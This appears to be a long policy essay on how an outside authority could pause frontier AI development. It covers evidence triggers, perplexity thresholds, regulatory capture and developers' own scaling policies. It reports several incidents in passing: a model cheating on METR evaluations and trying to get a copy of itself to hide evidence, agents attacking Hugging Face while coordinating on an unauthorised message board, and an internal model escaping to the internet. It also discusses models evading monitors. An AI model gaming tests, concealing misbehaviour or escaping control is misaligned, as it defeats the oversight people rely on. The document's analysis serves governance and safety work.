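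People outside the industry would need a say too. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still only an outline, would create a federal authority to approve AI companies valued below $1 billion, while Congress would approve larger ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the authority. The companies' boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A union representative may know little about whether a model can escape, but can explain in detail how a pause would harm workers.

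Foreign governments have been hearing mostly from the companies. In June, AI executives offered the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the leaders should accept only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on the American body for allied governments, because they expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept decisions from a body that American companies fund. Reserving seats only for allies would do nothing to persuade China. Under American law, foreign members probably could not vote on a binding order, but the body could show their governments the evidence before it voted and publish their responses.

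## What evidence would justify a pause

The main kinds of evidence that could justify a pause authority's vote to pause are computing power, capability evaluations, failed safeguards, incidents, and how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Earlier warnings are generally less direct evidence that a model is dangerous.

### Five candidate triggers

Computing power gives the earliest warning, because a regulator can estimate it from a company's plans before training begins. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that an international authority should oversee projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. But a fixed limit on computing power becomes less strict as training methods improve.

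*Capability evaluations* are more direct, but the developer must first at least partly train the model. They also become outdated. Jakub Pachocki writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

*Failed safeguards* show that people can use abilities the developer meant to block. These failures matter only if the abilities are dangerous, and the main dispute over Claude Fable 5 was whether they were. One company's broken safeguard is also weak evidence that another company's safeguards are broken.

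*Incidents* are the hardest evidence to dismiss because they happen outside a simulation. But they may come too late, and an authority hears about them only if somebody notices and reports them.

The *speed of AI-driven research* matters because it determines how long an authority has to respond to everything else. If models improve twice as fast, a safeguard that takes a year to build has to handle what used to be two years of progress. Outsiders cannot measure this speed well from released models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that companies have not released.

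Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR thinks, based on her colleagues' autumn report, that the company has already crossed it. Even if she is right, no outside body can order a pause as a result.

### OpenAI's thresholds based on perplexity

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, proposes log-perplexity as a measure that developers could track whatever dangers they expect. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−*L*</sup>.

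| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models Pachocki expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the scores. He considers this a reason to limit general progress, since the next improvement may bring a dangerous ability that no evaluator is testing for. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a burst of improvements in pre-training, faster than researchers can improve their methods of monitoring AI.

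This is why he wants shared limits that developers would not cross until monitoring reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on *monitorability*, how well people can follow what a model is doing.

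Monitoring now depends heavily on models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) explains that today's models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to leave information out of it even when told to. This could change if their reasoning drifts away from readable English, if training rewards them for hiding it, or if new designs reason in numbers instead of words. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. An authority could test such a successor by planting misbehaviour in a model's work and counting how often the monitor caught it, but OpenAI has not proposed a pass mark.

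#### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This is a serious weakness in a limit based on perplexity. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came after pre-training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress.

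Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. OpenAI's test text is its own internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify the results. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model can be compared with OpenAI's, but only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had permission to use the test data. A developer trying to stay under a limit based on code could train its model on less code, which would worsen its score without making the model less capable at other things.

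Nobody knows the lowest perplexity score a model could achieve. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so a small error in setting the limit could matter a great deal. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

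The proposal also lacks most of what an authority would need to enforce it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity may still be a better measure than computing power because it accounts for more efficient training methods. It seems most useful as a signal that a model needs closer examination before its developer continues.

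### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an experienced evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it tried to expose the hidden tests used to grade its work.

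| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

If a law required a pause at 50 hours, Sol would be well below the threshold on the first method and above it on the other two. The usual method makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work, but an authority worried about hacking might not want to ignore cheating, because finding a way into hidden files is itself a hacking skill. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

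METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was sensible, but it meant that an outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own test results.

#### Models that know they are being tested

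METR also found that Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. It said it might worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

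This makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra better aligned than Sol partly because Astra received fewer flags for misbehaviour. That judgement may well be right, but a model that had become better at recognising monitors could also receive fewer flags. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as their perplexity falls.

### How strong the evidence needs to be

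An authority does not need to be certain that a model is dangerous before ordering a pause. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm but prevents 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The authority should then order a pause when the probability of danger is above 1/50, or 2%. If a pause prevented only half as much harm, the threshold would be 4%.

Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have an 80 in 575 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%.

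That is far above 2%, so the authority should pause after one failed test, even though about six in seven such pauses would be unnecessary. If the model also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability rises to about 72%. Someone who agrees about the test's accuracy but thinks the loss would be only 5 units would pause only above 20%, so they would wait for the second result.

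If a test wrongly fails 5% of safe models and the authority tests 20 safe models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Requiring a model to fail two tests before ordering a pause reduces that chance to about 5%, but the authority then catches only 64% of dangerous models instead of 80%. It could order a short pause after the first failure and extend it only if the second test confirmed the danger, so most pauses caused by false alarms would last days instead of months.

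This works only if the errors are independent, as with the votes of the five members. Repeating a test with the same faulty instructions might leave the probability near 14%.

The authority would have little reason to trust a pass if dangerous models recognise tests and usually behave well during them. The test might then detect only 20% of dangerous models instead of 80%. A pass would lower the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.84%, compared with 0.2% for the better test. A failure would still raise the probability from 1% to about 4%, which is enough for a pause in this example.

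Nobody has reliable figures for these error rates in frontier AI or for the share of models that are dangerous. An authority could measure some of the error rates by testing models that researchers trained to misbehave, although such models may be easier to catch than a deceptive one.

### Who has to prove what

If evidence is missing or ambiguous, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the government would have to establish that an incident had occurred before it could act. For Sol, one of METR's methods gave 11.3 hours and another gave 71. If a rule set the threshold at 50 hours and also put the burden on the government, Sol's developer could continue, because nobody could show that the model had crossed it. If the developer instead had to prove that Sol was below the threshold, it would have to stop.

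Developers could meet this burden with a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's leaders now favour something close to this. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that people would stay in control of them, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Pachocki wants developers to look for weaknesses in one another's safety cases by the time anyone first uses a model near the next level, whether internally or in a release.

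An obvious weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and said the overall argument failed to consider that AI research might accelerate substantially. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic six months later suggests that this last criticism was important.

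No developer can prove that a model has no unknown dangers, so a law that required certainty would be a permanent ban. The authority would need to set an acceptable level of risk and employ people who could challenge the developer's argument. A reasonable compromise would let small or familiar models proceed unless the authority showed a danger, and shift the burden of proof to the developer once a model failed a test or crossed a threshold. The threshold would need to be fairly low, because crossing it would only start a review.

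### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers need to see the same evidence as the developer to challenge a safety case properly. The *embedded evaluators* that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) would have this access. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement in September, and OpenAI followed.

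The companies do not seem to have fully kept this promise so far. thezvi credits them with letting evaluators in, but writes that they have not given full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which the company says was separate from the embedded programme, shows how much a deeper review can find. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR received data on training and computing power, received results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Even with this access, METR's estimate that the rate of progress had roughly doubled was uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

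METR based this estimate partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the acceleration, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

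If a pause had been set to begin when progress doubled, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had reached the trigger. The public has even less evidence because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

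That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not from a pause authority. A law could require evaluators to send the authority their full evidence without the developer's consent. METR did not have that freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI had not made it change any conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

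### When an outside body could have acted on the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that the evidence an authority required would greatly affect how quickly it could respond. The main dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, and Fortune's reporting.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its agents |
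| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public knew about the attack, but OpenAI still had not traced it |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests | The public knew that two developers had a similar problem |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI published their investigations | The public had a detailed account |

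Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could not have justified a pause, because it did not connect the attack to a frontier developer. The authority could have acted against OpenAI on 20 July if the company had been required to report its conclusion immediately. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one for evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, the report could have arrived as late as 23 July. An embedded evaluator might have found the link sooner, but only by examining records whose importance OpenAI had missed for a week.

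An order to pause every developer required evidence that the danger extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic supplied some on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The breaches dated back to April, so checking Anthropic's test records earlier might have revealed a shared problem before the Hugging Face attack. By the end of July, an authority applying China's standard for the 737 MAX could reasonably have stopped all developers from running hacking tests with any route to the internet until they had checked their containment.

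An authority that required an explanation before declaring a pause would have waited until 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack. METR's *Featured Research* lists the group's investigation under that date. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

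These details do not settle whether the attack justified a pause on training. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) on 27 July stressed that the agents were still trying to complete a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. Amodei was more worried that within six to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument depends on a forecast of how quickly models will improve. An authority could therefore have halted the risky tests in July without accepting that forecast, but it would have needed much more evidence to halt training.

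## How such a body could be captured

A pause authority with good evidence could still decide wrongly if the companies it judged had gained influence over it. This is called *regulatory capture*, and the classic account is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake lobby hard, while members of the public each have too little at stake to organise. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not admitted a new major-route airline since 1938.

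An AI pause would divide costs and benefits in the same way. A handful of developers might each lose billions of dollars, while everyone would share the reduction in danger. Stigler's theory therefore predicts a body that rarely pauses anyone and, if the established companies can influence its rules, keeps out newcomers.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars alleged capture too easily. They would require a critic to show what the public interest was, that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry had intended the move and plausibly caused it. A regulator that agrees with a company is not necessarily captured, because the company may be right. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's looser definition, any process by which special interests affect what the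 state does. That definition would include nearly all successful lobbying, so the stricter test is more useful.

### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so US law lets it delegate checks to manufacturers' employees. The FAA used to appoint the individual Boeing engineers who did this work, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

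Boeing paid the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA at the company. In their final report of September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee described several occasions when these employees failed to protect the FAA's interests. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the program later implicated in both 737 MAX crashes, activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.

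In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to stricter certification and more pilot training. They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed. Boeing had a strong motive to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

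A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published in October 2019, found that Boeing had not fully updated its certification documents as MCAS changed during development. The FAA had delegated so much of the work, and knew so little about MCAS, that it could not assess the system independently. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

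It is debatable whether this was capture. The House report describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and the industry had lobbied for laws that widened delegation. But Congress also wanted delegation because it saved money, and an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulator still does some good. This looks like weak capture at most, since flying in the United States remained very safe.

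An AI authority would also be tempted to delegate to the developers, because they employ most of the specialists. METR already had to rely partly on OpenAI's own benchmark results when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Four ways to gain influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, nine control of information, seven the companies' prestige, and seven influence over the media. The experts mainly feared that capture would leave regulation missing, weak or lopsided. The counts don't measure how well each channel works, and the interviews predate the 2026 proposals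 for binding rules.

Money is the most obvious way to influence evaluators. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, so a halt to Anthropic's models could disrupt Accenture's own business. Anthropic wrote that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither yet existed.

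METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It raised $71 million in six months, mostly from foundations, although the companies give it large amounts of free model use. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleges that some of METR's support traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable vehicle owns Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, said Coefficient had not received them. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. A foundation with a stake that large would have a financial reason to oppose a pause, but this does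 not show that it influenced any of METR's findings.

Staff can move between evaluators and the companies they judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an embedded evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one. Matching Anthropic's salaries would require wealthy funders, and he expects these to be the same people who have invested in Anthropic.

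Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced similar connections among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that wants evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Many members employ former staff of AI companies or of the charities that fund evaluators. He applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and concludes that one clearly would. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR from judging Anthropic.

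Evaluators also depend on the developers for data and computing power. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Companies can also send a regulator so much technical detail that only the industry can follow the argument, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture" in 2010.

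Capture may be hardest to see in the choice of definitions. Instead of arguing against a pause, a company whose model had cheated on its tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, could persuade the authority to count cheating as failure, which might keep the model below the threshold. A company could also influence which developers count as "frontier" by proposing a revenue threshold just above its own.

### A body too lenient to stop anyone

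Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the law puts them there and the government can impose heavy fines.

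Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, thinks Hassabis's plan would give companies too much influence over the body's operation, finances and organisation. She thinks companies should not decide alone how much risk society accepts, and would prefer a public institution with its own experts. She argues that if a government called the pause, people would be less likely to suspect that it served the companies.

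Companies also try to prevent strict rules from being written. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose state AI rules that it considered too strict. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. This split in the industry makes it harder for any one company to control a regulator.

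METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, as it did over the May risk report, and this is the best evidence against the charge that it is lenient. But its criticism could not stop Anthropic from doing anything. If METR's judgement could start a pause, Anthropic would have much more reason to pressure it.

Capturing even one member could more than double the share of real dangers the body misses. In the earlier example, a five-member body that needed three votes for a pause missed 16% of real dangers. If one member always voted against a pause, three of the other four would have to vote for one, and the body would miss 35%.

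### A body that protects the largest companies

David Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he responded to Amodei's November plan by describing audits and assessments as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that such rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover everyone. A compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million.

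In September Sacks had also accused the companies of seeking a cartel, and METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, develops his argument. It predicts that a federal approval process would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from Meta's downloadable models, which it claims trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also objects that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would.

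Amodei's November essay answers part of this. His rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company that followed them would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than federal law in many areas. This weakens Ramos's suspicion that his proposals may be meant to forestall government regulation. But exempting smaller developers creates the problem that VandeHei and Allen raise in reply to Sacks, because people can download small models and modify them until few safeguards remain. If downloadable models really are four months behind, a pause on release that exempts their developers would delay a dangerous ability by only four months.

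A pause could also protect an incumbent more directly than paperwork does. Suppose developer A has just released a model and developer B is two months from finishing a similar one. A three-month pause on training would let A sell its model without that competitor for five months instead of two. An authority should therefore be wary of a company that calls for a pause on training just after a release. Anthropic delayed its own training, which is some evidence against Sacks's charge because its rivals did not have to stop.

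*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It gives more weight to the risk that lawyers, teachers, media companies and other groups whose incomes AI threatens could press a central regulator to hold the technology back. Sacks also has interests, as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence.

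### A body that a government uses against companies it dislikes

Political misuse of such a body would be just as damaging as capture, though Carpenter and Moss's definition would count it as capture only if the industry was behind it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows why companies worry about this. The government published no standard, so outsiders could not rule out that it was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute between them.

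Sacks, who defended that suspension, fears how Democrats would use the same power. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with its complaints about "disinformation". His example is the plan of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, who campaigned for an independent agency that could inspect AI companies, block releases and order a pause or a shutdown.

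El-Sayed's plan is about safety, though, not opinions. Congress could write that limit into law, along with the protections against favouritism that Amodei suggested in June. The bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation before the election would have let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. A joint pause would also be a poor way to target one company, because it would stop that company's rivals too.

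### Remedies

*Levies set by statute* would keep companies from withholding money after an unwelcome finding. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and required listed companies to fund it. The US drug regulator also collects fees from companies, but it renegotiates them with the industry every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews. If an AI levy were based on current revenue, a pause would reduce the authority's own income. Basing the levy on revenue from earlier years would mostly avoid this.

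*Several competing evaluators* could make matters worse if developers chose among them, since the most lenient would attract the most work. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. An AI authority could assign evaluators in the same way, but it would have far fewer to choose from, and many know one another. A model's tendency to deceive is also much harder to recheck than pollution.

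Published dissents would have helped in the Boeing case, where FAA specialists lost arguments that the public never heard. The authority's technical staff, as well as its voting members, should therefore be able to publish objections. They would need protection from retaliation, since Boeing's survey suggests that many people keep quiet without it.

*Public-interest seats* give a vote to people who would suffer from an accident but do not profit from AI. A member without technical staff or access to confidential evidence would have to rely on the companies' explanations, so each seat needs its own budget. The choice of member also matters, because Bak-Coleman's criticism would apply to a representative from a charity whose funders own shares in a developer.

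*Outside review of decisions not to pause* would give people who wanted a pause something like a developer's right to appeal. Congress could require a second panel to examine every case in which a model reached a trigger but the authority let its developer continue. If that panel also had five members, needed three votes and could order the pause itself, the chance of missing a danger would fall from 16% to about 3%, while the chance of a false alarm would rise from 0.9% to 1.7%. A company would also have to influence two groups instead of one. These error rates assume that the panels judge independently, so the second would need its own evaluators and its own right to inspect companies' records.

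## Why developers have kept the decision

Companies have mostly given reasons other than fear of a captured or politicised authority for keeping the decision to themselves, though that fear would be a respectable reason. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work and asked for common rules, but neither gave anyone outside the company the power to stop its work.

### Who can stop work inside each company

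The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and these two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose the board.

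The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger its rivals already create. This gives the trustees something like a veto, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and the policy does not specify who decides when that argument is important enough to need their approval.

Outside reviewers can only comment on Anthropic's reports. The company must hire at least one reviewer if a report omits important information and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The reviewer may receive the report a week after the board does and then has 30 days to respond, by which time the two executives have already decided.

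OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also kept the decision in-house in the frameworks they published in 2025, though they may have changed the details since. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards. Company leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw them. Google DeepMind sent its plans for handling dangerous abilities to internal councils. At Meta, senior managers decided whether a model could go ahead, and the company promised to stop developing any model of "critical" risk that it could not make safer. xAI made specific employees responsible for specific risks and said it might temporarily shut down a dangerous system.

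### How rivals' behaviour changes the rules

Some of these frameworks let a company do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI's allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it first had to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Meta's framework depended on rivals less directly. It treated a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that merely matched one already available might not count as critical.

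Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but until it did, the promise applied regardless of what its rivals were doing.

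The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay development and release in only two situations, both involving models that pass the threshold for automating AI research:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
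- *Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards.* It will delay until its own are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic leads by four months and needs six months to build a safeguard. It must start the delay, but after about three months its lead may no longer be significant, and it can resume with half the work unfinished. Now suppose Anthropic and two competitors are level, and one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not ahead and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from its commitment. Since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, this second case is probably the usual one.

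The policy allows Anthropic to do more than it promises. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The July version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a promise only to consider a pause.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a believable account of how in-house triggers fail. Anthropic responded by weakening the consequence of crossing a threshold. It could instead have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed it, which would have removed the temptation to avoid admitting it and kept the original commitment.

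A company that sets its own trigger for a pause can also change it. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the last one changed the definition of the research threshold. The company said the definition had been hard to make precise, which is plausible given METR's uncertain measurements in the autumn. But only the board had to approve the change, after consulting the trust.

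### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes paused without being ordered to. The table covers three pauses at OpenAI and two at Anthropic.

| Pause | What prompted it | What outsiders could check | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, part of its training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | The attack, but not which training had stopped | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, training of its most powerful models, September | An internal model's escape to the internet | Very little beyond OpenAI's own account | OpenAI |
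| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its researchers' safety concerns | Whether the model was on sale | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, pre-training of its next model, November to January | A stricter internal standard | A brief disclosure to investors | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones | Worry about recursive self-improvement | Almost nothing, unless an evaluator reports on it | Anthropic, which can change the rule |

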